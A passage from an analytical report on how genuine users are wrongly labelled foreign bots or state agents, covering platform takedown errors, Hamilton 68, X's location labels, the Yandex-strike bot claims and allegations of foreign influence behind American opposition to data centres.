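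Access Now describes a similar case in Egypt in September 2019, when a Facebook takedown for coordinated inauthentic behaviour disabled the accounts of the activist Hend Nafea, the artist Ganzeer and the journalist Ahmad Hasan al-Sharqawi. It does not explain how this happened or say whether Facebook restored the accounts.

### Twitter's apologies

Twitter's clearest admission concerns its suspension of Chinese-language users, which began late on 31 May 2019, days before the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The suspended users included lawyers, activists, students and nationalists. The New York Times' *Twitter Takes Down Accounts of China Dissidents Ahead of Tiananmen Anniversary* (2019) reports that one human rights worker counted more than 100 of them, and activists quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2019) put the figure in the hundreds. One suspended user had helped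 to document the disappearance of Uighurs in Xinjiang.

Twitter apologised the next day. It said the suspensions were part of its routine work against spam and other inauthentic behaviour, which sometimes caught "false positives", and that the Chinese authorities had not reported the accounts. It began restoring accounts at once and directed the other users to its appeal form, according to The Next Web (2019). A day later some users were still locked out. Twitter did not accuse anyone of working for a foreign state. The only such accusation was against Twitter itself, which Senator Marco Rubio called a censor for the Chinese government.

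Twitter never disclosed how many of the suspensions were mistakes, but it maintained that a significant proportion of the accounts it suspended that week had broken its rules. James Griffiths, a CNN producer, suggested that dissidents' accounts might attract many bot followers or other spam-like activity, which would explain why a general filter had affected one small community so heavily. Twitter did not confirm this explanation.

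Twitter challenges so many accounts that such mistakes are easy to overlook. B&T's *Twitter Slammed For Removing Anti-China Accounts On Eve Of Tiananmen Square Anniversary* quotes a statement in which Twitter says it challenged between 8 and 10 million accounts a week. If it wrongly suspended 100 dissidents in one of those weeks, they would account for about one in every 80,000 to 100,000 challenges. An engineer watching the overall error rate would not notice them, although they included many of the best-known voices in a small community.

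The suspensions of February 2022 are different because Twitter was enforcing a rule about content and did not accuse the users of being fake or foreign. On the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended around a dozen accounts that were posting about Russian troop movements. Many users assumed that Russian bots had reported the accounts in bulk. Twitter denied this and told Reuters (2022) that it had misapplied its rule on synthetic and manipulated media while looking for false stories. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, blamed human moderators, according to Engadget's *Twitter restores suspended accounts that tracked Russian military activity*. Twitter had already restored some of the accounts when it admitted the error. The case is a reason not to assume that human reviewers will catch what software gets wrong.

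The five main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Charge | Foreign label | Admission and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington protest, 2018 | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | None from Facebook; senators blamed Russia | No error admitted; Facebook offered to publicise a new event |
| Chinese-language users, 2019 | Platform manipulation | None | "False positives"; restoration began within about a day |
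| Tunisian users, 2020 | No reason given | Only through a probable link to a foreign-interference takedown | "Technical error"; 28 accounts restored, some within two days |
| Sandinista supporters, 2021 | Government troll farm | None; Meta called it domestic | No error admitted |
| Troop trackers, 2022 | Manipulated media | None | Error admitted; accounts restored within days |

No platform in these cases admitted to calling a genuine dissenter a foreign agent. The mistakes they admitted were all removals for inauthenticity, for breaking a content rule, or for no stated reason. In Washington the foreign label came from outside the company, and in Tunisia it spread to people Facebook had never named. Either platforms seldom make this mistake, or they seldom publish enough for anyone to detect it.

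### What the published counts leave out

Facebook's report on the Tunisian network is typical of what the company published in those years. For each operation, it gives the number of accounts, pages and groups removed, their follower counts and advertising spending, a few sample posts, and a sentence or two on who was responsible. It gives no figures for appeals, reinstatements or mistakes. Facebook published the report a day after apologising to Meshkal for the technical error, but the report does not mention the error. Its only dated correction is to the number of accounts in an unrelated Iraqi network.

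A correction to takedown figures is not necessarily evidence that a platform removed accounts by mistake. On 5 November 2021 Meta lowered its Nicaraguan figures from 937 Facebook accounts to 896, from 140 pages to 132, and from 363 Instagram accounts to 362. The total fell by 50, to 1,414. If all 50 were reinstatements, Meta had reversed 3.4 per cent of the takedown in four days. But duplicates or a miscount would also have lowered the total, and Meta explained only that the new numbers reflected "the latest data". Facebook also changed figures in its *March 2020 Detailed CIB Report* (2020) after publication, so such revisions were not unusual.

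Twitter gave outsiders much more material to check than Facebook did. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* (2020) examined one release that held 1,152 accounts attributed to a pro-Kremlin group called Current Policy, along with all 3.4 million of their tweets. That is about 3,000 tweets per account, so a reader who doubts that someone belonged to the operation can at least read what that person wrote. After Facebook's Nicaragua takedown, DFRLab could retrieve posts from only 240 of the 1,414 items removed. In the Tunisia case, Carvin could not show journalists the list of accounts without Facebook's permission.

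Even a complete set of tweets has a serious limitation for this purpose, because Twitter chose which accounts to include, and its releases cover those it attributed to a state operation. The releases left out the Chinese dissidents of 2019 because Twitter had suspended them as suspected spammers, and once it restored them there was no takedown to record. Twitter also published no report on the Sandinista accounts it suspended in 2021. Outsiders learned of those suspensions only because the users complained.

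The totals that companies announced in 2026 have the same limitation. Meta's tally of networks by country and X's total for October cover everything the companies removed, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many of those removals were wrong. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. An overall reversal rate would still be a poor guide to errors in influence-operation removals, because it would combine a few hundred disputed political accounts with millions of decisions about spam, nudity and counterfeit goods.

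The Tunisian case comes closest to providing an estimate. If Carvin is right that the innocent accounts were disabled in the same sweep but were not among the 182, Facebook disabled at least 210 accounts and later restored 28, or 13 per cent. If the 21 unresolved cases on IWatch's list were also mistakes, the share rises to more than a fifth. These figures come from one sweep whose errors made the news, so they are probably worse than usual. They also omit anyone who lost an account but did not come to the attention of local organisations or newspapers.

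## How is an account judged to be foreign, and how does that judgement fail?

In July 2018, Facebook would not name a country behind the pages linked to the Washington protest, even though its investigators could see who had logged into them and how their operators had paid for advertisements. Most people who call an account Russian, Chinese or Iranian have far less evidence, and some have only the opinions it posts.

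### Evidence from strong to weak

Evidence helps attribute an account to a foreign state if it is common among accounts the state runs and rare among other accounts. The list below gives the main kinds of evidence in rough order of strength.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How a genuine user could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and company records | Banks, prosecutors, platforms that sell advertising | Taking money without knowing its source |
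| Shared devices and logins | The platform | Sharing a computer in a campaign office |
| Network addresses | The platform and internet providers | Using a VPN, travelling or emigrating |
| Working hours | Anyone who can collect the posts | Living in the same time zone |
| Language errors | Anyone who can read the posts | Writing in a second language |
| Agreement with a state's views | Anyone who can read the posts | Having the same opinion |

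In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which paid American commentators to make videos. Transfers that large are hard to explain innocently, but according to the indictment, the company's founders had deceived two of the commentators about who was paying. Payment records can therefore be strong evidence of who sponsored a message without showing that the speaker was insincere.

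Device records can connect accounts that never interact in public. A platform may find that one phone has logged into thirty profiles, or that thirty profiles share a recovery number. This is good evidence that the same operator runs the accounts, but investigators can use it to identify a country only if they already know whose phone it is.

Network addresses occasionally reveal where an operator is. In 2016 "Guccifer 2.0", who published emails stolen from American Democrats, claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that the operator once forgot to switch on a VPN and left a Moscow address in a social media company's logs, and that American investigators traced the address to the GRU. Careful operators leave no such address, and neither did the network behind the Washington event.

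Outsiders can see the remaining evidence, but it is much weaker. An account that posts during Moscow office hours could also be run from Istanbul, Riyadh or Nairobi, which keep the same time all year, or from Kyiv or Bucharest, which share it in summer. Russian speakers often leave out "the" and "a" in English, but so do Ukrainians and Poles, whose languages also lack articles. Operators can now ask a language model to correct these mistakes, as some Russian users did before OpenAI banned them in August 2026.

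The kind of evidence used to judge an account matters a great deal. Suppose a state runs one in every 1,000 accounts that discuss a war. If 90 per cent of the state's accounts and 10 per cent of the others demand an end to arms deliveries, the state runs less than 1 per cent of the accounts making that demand. Now suppose investigators find a set of phones that have logged into 40 per cent of the state's accounts but only one genuine account in 100,000. The state runs about 98 per cent of the accounts on those phones.

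Several weak signs that an account is foreign add up to stronger evidence only if they have different causes. A Russian-speaking pensioner in Riga who dislikes NATO may post during Moscow hours in summer, when the two cities' clocks match, leave out "a" and "the" in English, and share clips from Russian television, all because of the same background.

An account can be run from abroad without a foreign state directing it. BuzzFeed News reported in 2016 that young people in Veles, a town in North Macedonia, were running more than 100 pro-Trump websites because the advertising paid well. Many of their stories were false, but the advertising income is enough to explain why they published them. To establish state direction, investigators need evidence beyond location that a state instructed, employed or paid the people running the accounts.

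Outsiders also have trouble checking a platform's attributions. *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026), an article for the German research centre CeMAS, explains that they can hardly see which accounts the platforms identify or how reliable the methods are. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers seek access to public data and, under certain conditions, internal data, but the procedures are often slow and platforms frequently reject applications.

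### Opinion as a substitute for origin: Hamilton 68

Hamilton 68 was a website that followed about 600 Twitter accounts and showed the hashtags, topics and links they used most. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the American think tank the German Marshall Fund, launched it in August 2017 to track Russian influence operations. News organisations and politicians cited it regularly. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret, so outsiders could not check whether they were Russian.

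*The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, published by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, describes how the dashboard's team selected accounts. The team started from users who openly supported Russia, users who spread disinformation in step with RT and its sister outlet Sputnik, and accounts that seemed to use automation to boost others in these networks, which produced networks of thousands of accounts. The team then scored each account by how much it interacted with the rest of its network and how closely it resembled the seed accounts, and kept those that scored highest. These scores measure how close an account is to a set of opinions and the people who share them, but not where its user lives or who employs them.

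The methodology acknowledges that some users on the list had no connection to the Russian government, and that some might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network. It also says the list was at least 98 per cent accurate, which would mean that at most 12 of the 600 accounts were irrelevant. But an American who sincerely agreed with Russia about Syria and shared RT's articles every day counted as a correct entry, so the list could have met the 98 per cent standard even if most of its accounts belonged to people like that.

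In late 2017, Twitter worked out which accounts the Hamilton 68 dashboard was tracking by studying the requests the dashboard sent to Twitter's servers. The findings became public in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails in Racket News. Of the 644 accounts, 36 were registered in Russia, and many of those had ties to RT. Twitter's staff judged that the list consisted largely of "legitimate people", mostly in the United States, Canada and Britain, along with some spammy or nearly dead accounts. It included the conservative writer David Horowitz, the left-wing editor Joe Lauria and a British satirist. Twitter's policy chief followed the satirist and could not remember any tweets about Russia from that account. Yoel Roth, who worked on trust and safety at the company, wrote that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being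 Russian bots".

The figure of 36 is not decisive by itself, since a competent Russian operator would avoid registering an account in Russia. But Twitter also looked for signs that the accounts were fake, automated or spammy, using data that the dashboard's makers did not have. It found that most of the list was neither "strongly Russian nor strongly bots", which is the best evidence available about who ran the accounts.

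The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which made the dashboard, has a partial defence. In a later fact sheet, it maintains that it never described every account as a bot or as Russian, and that reporters and politicians ignored its warnings. One such warning, *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, published about six months after the launch, states that some of the accounts were real users and that many were not in Russia. This counts against Taibbi's description of the project as a deliberate fraud. Journalists were careless with the dashboard. The Daily Dot, which reported Twitter's findings in 2023, had itself run three stories based on it, including one about the Parkland school shooting.

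Other parts of the reply are weaker. The fact sheet defends including some accounts on the grounds that their owners had written for RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often retweeted. Writing for RT is a real connection, though an open one. Journalists cannot, however, control who retweets their employer. The fact sheet also says that the team did not individually verify all the accounts, whereas the original methodology had cited a manual review of the final list as partial support for its accuracy figure of 98 per cent. Both statements could be true if the review was quick, but a quick review would not justify much confidence in that figure.

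The dashboard also had no control accounts, so when a hashtag about a shooting or a memo rose to the top, a reader could not tell whether it was just as popular among ordinary Americans with similar politics. This mattered in early 2018 for #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo that criticised the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump adviser. The Alliance points out that accounts Twitter later linked to foreign operations used the hashtag more than 5,000 times. That is evidence of foreign interest in the campaign, but the Alliance's own analysts thought at the time that Russian-linked accounts probably made up a "very, very small percentage" of it.

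Twitter did not publish what it knew. Roth wanted to give the Alliance an ultimatum to release the list, but colleagues advised caution, and the company did no more than privately steer reporters away. The people on the list could not object because they did not know they were on it. The Alliance closed the dashboard in December 2018 and replaced it with one that follows only official and state-backed accounts, whose origin is known.

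### "Ian56"

The British government made a similar mistake in public in April 2018. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury and a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, officials told the Guardian that Russia was using automated accounts to spread disinformation. One of their examples was @Ian56789, which had posted about 100 times a day for twelve days and, according to the government's analysis, reached 23 million users. Many of the posts argued that the Douma attack was staged.

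Within days the owner, a British man, appeared on Sky News and said he was neither a bot nor a Russian agent. Another account that officials had named belonged to a Syrian Australian commentator who often appeared on video.

Somebody who is awake for sixteen hours can reach about one hundred posts a day by posting or retweeting every ten minutes, so that rate does not prove an account is automated. The interview showed that the man was not a bot. It could not rule out that someone was paying him, but the government had published no evidence of that. What it had was his high posting rate and an opinion that suited Moscow. After the Iraq war, plenty of people in Britain distrusted official accounts of chemical weapons without any prompting from a foreign government.

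### Lists that governments pass on

When a government supplies a list of suspects, the recipient may assume that it is based on intelligence. But much of the evidence for the supposed Chinese network that the US State Department announced in May 2020 seems to have been who followed whom. Twitter emails that Taibbi published in January 2023 describe a list of nearly 250,000 accounts that each followed at least two Chinese diplomatic accounts. The list included Canadian officials and a CNN account.

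People follow accounts for many reasons. A reporter who covers Beijing follows Chinese diplomats for work, as do trade officials, scholars and critics of the Chinese government. A covert account might follow them too, so the rule may well have caught some real operators, but it would also have flagged many people with a professional interest in China.

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, sent the FBI lists of accounts that it accused of spreading Russian disinformation. The FBI forwarded the lists to American platforms. The House Judiciary Committee published some of this material in July 2023. One of the Instagram accounts listed was the US State Department's Russian-language account. The committee's Republican majority was hostile to the FBI's contacts with platforms and had a political motive for publicising the error, but anybody who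 opened the account would have seen that it belonged to the State Department.

The list the FBI sent to Twitter included Aaron Maté, a journalist sharply critical of Western policy on Ukraine. Roth replied that he saw American and Canadian journalists on the list. He said Twitter would look for inauthentic accounts, but was unlikely to act against real journalists for a pro-Russian stance without evidence of a covert tie to a government.

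Roth was asking for the missing part of the attribution. The SBU was defending a country that Russia had invaded, so it had good reason to watch Russian propaganda closely. It also had reason to treat anyone who repeated Moscow's arguments as part of the enemy's effort, but repeating those arguments is poor evidence that someone works for Russia. When the FBI forwarded the lists, it gave them the authority of a second agency without adding any evidence about the people on them.

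### X's country labels

In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where it believes each account is based, along with the app store through which the user connects. Until then, only the platform could see this. Users immediately looked up their political opponents and found some popular accounts that posed as American Trump supporters but were apparently in Nigeria, Bangladesh or Eastern Europe.

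If the labels were right, those accounts had deceived their followers, but the labels could not show that a government was behind the accounts. X shares revenue with users whose posts attract attention, and posts about American politics attract a lot, so many of the owners may have been posting for money, as the young people of Veles did.

Some of the labels were wrong. X at first also displayed the country where each account was created, but withdrew that field almost immediately because it was unreliable for older accounts. Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, explained that blocks of internet addresses had changed owners over the years. An address that belonged to a British provider when somebody joined in 2010 might now belong to a foreign one. VPNs, travel and satellite connections also caused errors in the current location that X displayed.

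Within days, users also circulated fake images showing the US Department of Homeland Security's account as based in Israel. Both the department and Bier denied that X had ever displayed that location. Most readers see a label as a screenshot, and a forged screenshot looks the same as a real one.

X will usually show the right location for a user in Ohio who posts without a VPN. Its mistakes mostly affect people who need a VPN to reach X, like the Iranian activists whose accounts displayed foreign locations.

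### Mistaking the sponsor: Romania and Alabama

Investigators may correctly conclude that somebody organised a campaign and still be unsure who paid for it. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who admired Vladimir Putin, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his support had built up on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

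The court acted after Romania's president declassified intelligence documents. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in supporting Georgescu in the last two weeks of the campaign. Nearly 800 dated from 2016 and had been barely active before then. One Romanian user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The documents argued that the campaign's organisation suggested that a state was behind it, and compared its methods with those of earlier Russian operations in Ukraine and Moldova. They also reported Russian hostility and cyberattacks on the election's computer systems. But they contained no public evidence that Russia had paid or instructed the people who ran the TikTok campaign.

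One part of the campaign then turned out to have a Romanian sponsor. In a series of paid videos, more than 100 influencers had described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and the comments underneath filled with support for Georgescu. The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported in December 2024 that the country's tax authority had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, a pro-European party in the government that had its own candidate. The party said it had paid for a general campaign and someone had hijacked it. The agency it hired said it had not asked the influencers to promote Georgescu.

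This finding weakens the case for Russian direction because the intelligence documents had treated the influencer videos as a copy of a Russian technique. But it does not explain the 25,000 accounts or the large payments, and a foreign operator could have hijacked videos that a Romanian party had bought. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general said investigators had found companies with Russian links behind parts of the online campaign. On this evidence, Russia probably helped Georgescu and so did Romanians, some of them by accident, but nobody has established how much each contributed.

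The annulment also cancelled the votes of more than two million people who had voted for him. These voters were real, whoever ran the accounts, and evidence about who sponsored the campaign cannot show why each of them voted for him.

People can also fake foreign support for a domestic opponent to discredit them. Jonathon Morgan, who had helped to develop the techniques behind Hamilton 68, took part in a secret project during the Alabama Senate election of December 2017. According to Racket News, the project created online chatter suggesting that Russian bots supported the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. The New York Times exposed the project a year later and quoted an internal description of it as a "false flag" operation. Morgan called it a small experiment. Moore's genuine supporters had done nothing to justify the label, but a detector that relied on names, language and followers would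 have confirmed it, because the project faked those features.

### The Yandex strikes

The belief that Russian accounts had vanished in October 2026 spread because people thought they had found a simple way to tell which accounts were Russian. They reasoned that if nationalist accounts in Germany, Britain and America went quiet after Ukraine struck three Yandex data centres between 7 and 11 October, those accounts must have been Russian.

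Politicians quickly took up the mistaken attribution, and it became an argument for military action. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the strikes on Yandex had reduced the number of bots promoting pro-Kremlin hatred, a claim many researchers disputed (Allnutt, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*). Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers*).

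The best-known chart came from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. It correctly showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak on 11 October. But it measured web crawlers, and many people took the word "bot" to mean a fake social media account, as Holnburger points out. Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) adds that even malicious web bots moved to other networks rather than disappearing.

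People sharing the chart attached it to unrelated communities. One version, with 674,000 views, placed it beside the logo of Reform UK, although the chart contained no data about the party. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a different graph in which activity around Germany's AfD fell by 30 per cent and then 56 per cent. He added that this would be telling if confirmed. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day. Graphika noted that the graph did not identify a platform or source. *Fact check* (Gilbert, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, found significant inconsistencies in the graph and nothing to support the claim.

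The suspicion soon reached people outside the nationalist right. Users also pointed to a fall in posts on X containing "Free Palestine" and "genocide", according to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026). Researchers told the broadcaster that some of the graphs included an incomplete day. A chart made at 6 p.m. leaves out the last six hours of the day, so its final point will usually drop even if people are posting at the usual rate.

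Besides the AfD communities, Graphika checked other groups that some of the posts had named: supporters of Donald Trump and Reform UK, and critics of Anthony Fauci, the former American health official. Using public counts from Reddit and its own maps of political communities, it found no notable decline in any of them. None lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. That matters more than the total number of posts, because a few very busy accounts could disappear without changing the total much, and those are the accounts people most often suspect of being bots.

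Graphika saw clearer declines in Russian-speaking spaces. Some Russian operators might have lost access to tools they needed. But Yandex provides search, maps, email and other services to millions of ordinary Russians, so an outage could also have disrupted their day and changed what they posted about.

Two monitoring groups looked at Russian messaging directly and reached somewhat different results. LetsData found that the Russia-linked bot networks it tracks kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had earlier spread fake versions of the German newspaper Die Welt was now promoting a fake Ukrainian news site. A month later, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) described a study by the Ukrainian group CAT-UA. On 8 and 11 October, when strikes halted two of the data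 centres, the study found that pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of the five topics it followed.

The CAT-UA result is indirect evidence of a partial dip in pro-Kremlin messaging, so the strikes may have had some effect. But messaging on a topic can also fall because the news has moved on. Even a confirmed dip would not be evidence that any particular AfD supporter was Russian. The groups measured different things, and both results are compatible with Graphika's finding about the Western communities.

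An internet shutdown in Iran silenced fake British profiles that Cyabra was following in 2025. This was a better test than the Yandex claims, because the analysts had a list of suspects beforehand and almost everyone in Iran lost their connection. The Yandex claims were not based on such a list, and a strike on one company's data centres does not disconnect Russia, so an operator in St Petersburg could have kept posting from a phone.

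Many people were relying instead on an impression that social media had become more pleasant. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, distinguishes these anecdotes from measurements of what changed, and warns that shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to check. Experts quoted by Combs (2026), in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'*, thought that people had begun to "see what they wanted to see". It is more comfortable to believe that one's opponents are foreign bots than that they are neighbours who vote. X could have compared the accused accounts' logins before and after the strikes. Outside researchers could not, so they had to show that the accounts were still posting. By the time Graphika published its figures, the six most popular claims had already drawn millions of views.

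## Was American opposition to data centres a foreign campaign?

In early May 2026, officials in Box Elder County, Utah, approved the Stratos Project, a data centre planned for 40,000 acres. Hundreds of people protested, saying that officials had pushed the project through without properly consulting the public. Within days, the project's lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian businessman known from the television show *Shark Tank*, blamed China for the opposition.

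O'Leary said on Fox News that his staff had done "a deep dig into the IP addresses" and found "two cells inside of Utah" (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). He identified the cells as Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates, and named several of their current or former employees. Gabi Finlayson, a senior partner at Elevate, replied that nobody pays the firm to make content, "let alone any foreign government". She said the firm had posted about the data centre but had no central role in the campaign against it.

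IP addresses could not have supported O'Leary's conclusion. A private investor has no ordinary way to get the addresses people post from, and even a Chinese address would not show who was funding a nonprofit in Utah. The Alliance's communications director recalled that O'Leary had also claimed to have evidence of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Those documents predate the protest, so they cannot rule out a later payment, but O'Leary produced no evidence of one. He had called his evidence "irrefutable" and later said he had "no evidence" (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*). By September he was facing a defamation suit.

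Other prominent people made similar claims about the whole country. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that "some of this is foreign-sourced dark money" (political spending whose donors stay hidden). A single foreign grant to one group would make his remark about money true, but it would not make the opposition in Box Elder County less local. On *All-In*, a podcast hosted by wealthy technology investors, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was "starting to feel or seem like" the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign.

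### What foreign operators did

Foreign operators did join the dispute, and OpenAI has the best evidence. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. The accounts probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

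The users asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. Some of the comics were about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power companies bid to guarantee future supply, and drew on reporting by a legitimate regional newspaper. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the material on X beside links to real news stories. The users also had ChatGPT edit reports on their own work. The reports described creating believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that platforms would not notice the coordination.

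These records show that the operators planned the deception. They are weaker evidence of the Chinese state's role, since OpenAI calls the link to provincial governments only likely. The motive is plausible, however. In 2022 Spamouflage, the China-linked network that later posed as American voters, attacked the mining company Lynas over a rare-earths plant planned for Texas. It then targeted two other companies that had announced new production in North America.

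OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded in interfering with it.

The broadest survey of foreign activity is Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026). Alethea, a Washington firm that tracks online threats for companies, counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, or about four a day. The Russian broadcaster RT ran a segment on local communities fighting data centres, and China Daily reported that the AI boom was sending American electricity bills "skyrocketing".

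Alethea also found covert activity. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, published fake articles on websites that imitated TechCrunch and Gizmodo. One article warned that a magnitude-7.4 earthquake would strike a data centre within 35 days. On Facebook, anonymous operators in Bangladesh ran pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and shared AI-generated pictures attacking data centres.

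The earthquake story was about a site in Hrazdan, Armenia, so it shows Russian interest in data centres but not an attempt to stop one in the United States. The operators in Bangladesh deceived their American readers, but Alethea does not connect them to any government. 404 Media found hundreds of similar pages and suggested using them to gauge what Americans already worry about. If spammers choose subjects that are already popular, their pages are more a result of the opposition than a cause of it.

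Alethea also does not compare the 700 mentions with figures for other American controversies, so a reader cannot tell whether state media gave data centres special attention or just covered them as news.

Richards reviewed Alethea's examples and concluded that nearly all of them translated, reposted or reframed work by American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Pro-Russian accounts circulated thermal images of data centres that the American broadcaster PBS had aired. Chinese articles about household bills repeated reporting by Reuters and The New York Times. This is Richards's reading, but Alethea did not dispute it, and replied that foreign actors often do not need to invent falsehoods. The pro-Russian accounts may have misled Americans about who was sharing the thermal images, but not about the heat the data centres produced.

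Alethea told Richards that its analysis of the activity "does not attempt to measure impact" and that suggesting otherwise would be dishonest. Yet it also warns that, left unchecked, the activity leads to "stalled permits, radicalized opposition" and projects too unpopular to finish. The firm has no measurements of impact to support that prediction.

Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel that Alethea also tracked, dismissed OpenAI's June findings and called the resistance to data centres "organic". Alethea suspects that Rybar wanted to discredit accusations of interference in advance, which is plausible. But Alethea itself describes the opposition as real and homegrown, so sharing Rybar's view of it is not a sound reason to flag someone as part of a foreign campaign.

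The claims about money mostly concern Neville Roy Singham, a former technology executive based in Shanghai who has funded left-wing American groups. Nomani (2026), in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*, reports that he sent a total of $285 million through a philanthropy fund and two shell corporations. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire aligned with Beijing funds groups such as Code Pink, and that groups in this network now focus somewhat more on data centres. In one or two places, they and many angry residents have helped to block a project.

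This is the best support for Burgum's remark about foreign money, if money from a private donor in Shanghai counts as foreign. But the $285 million went to activists and media working on many subjects, and neither Nomani nor Masley says how much of it paid for campaigns against data centres. The donor's sympathy for Beijing also does not show that Beijing chose the targets.

People have called all of the following activities foreign influence, although they differ in almost every respect that matters for that judgement.

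| Activity | Hidden identity | Role of a foreign state | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in China | Yes | Provincial governments were likely clients | Americans, and Chinese people abroad |
| State media | No | Open | Mixed, much of it outside the US |
| Storm-1516's fake articles | Yes | Russian operation | Western readers, about a site in Armenia |
| Facebook pages run from Bangladesh | Yes | None shown | Americans |
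| Groups with Singham's money | Activists open, funding partly obscured | None shown | Americans |

### How 200 accounts became 200,000

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. About 200 of them, or 0.1 per cent, had posted about American AI and energy policy. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), these accounts wrote about strained electricity grids and rising prices, and shared cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X said only that the posts "could manipulate a legitimate debate".

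Much of the coverage was less careful. Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, in the Daily Wire, opened with "a staggering 200,000 inauthentic accounts" and put the profiles that posted about AI and energy "at the center of the effort", although they were one account in a thousand. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* described the whole farm in its headline as posting against data centres, and reported that X had removed the accounts, whereas Axios found it unclear what X would do about them.

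Axios's headline made a bigger leap by presenting 200 accounts as the cause of a national mood. The article itself suggested roughly the opposite, describing organic opposition as "very real" and pointing to videos of residents crowding into council meetings.

Politicians drew on the announcement too. Deseret News (2026) quotes Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, saying of the Chinese that "they want us to lose" and want America "afraid to build". He may be right about what Beijing wants, but that is not evidence of why somebody in Ohio or Utah objects to a data centre. The number of accounts is not much evidence either. The protest in Box Elder County alone drew hundreds of people, so that one county probably had at least as many real opponents as X had found accounts discussing the subject.

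Outsiders also have little evidence with which to check X's finding. In October 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at that year's midterm elections. The researchers could see that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 per cent, had received no likes. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, contrasts that practice with X's announcement.

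In October, X suspended 13,000 accounts. The company said that it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations", and that they had posted about candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum", according to Sunil. The suspensions are evidence of foreign interest in the midterms, not of a campaign against data centres, so adding these accounts to the August total would overstate the evidence for such a campaign.

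### How many Americans objected

Opposition grew quickly. Masley cites two polls in which the news site Heatmap asked registered voters about a data centre being built near them. *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (Roth, 2026) cites a Gallup poll broken down by party, and Axios gives figures from the University of Pennsylvania and YouGov.

| Poll | Date | Result |
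|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Evenly split on a local data centre |
| University of Pennsylvania | February and March 2026 | 49% opposed locally |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% opposed locally, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% opposed locally, 21% in support |
| University of Pennsylvania | Early August 2026 | 61% opposed locally |
| YouGov | Late August 2026 | 47% called new data centres bad for the country, 24% good |

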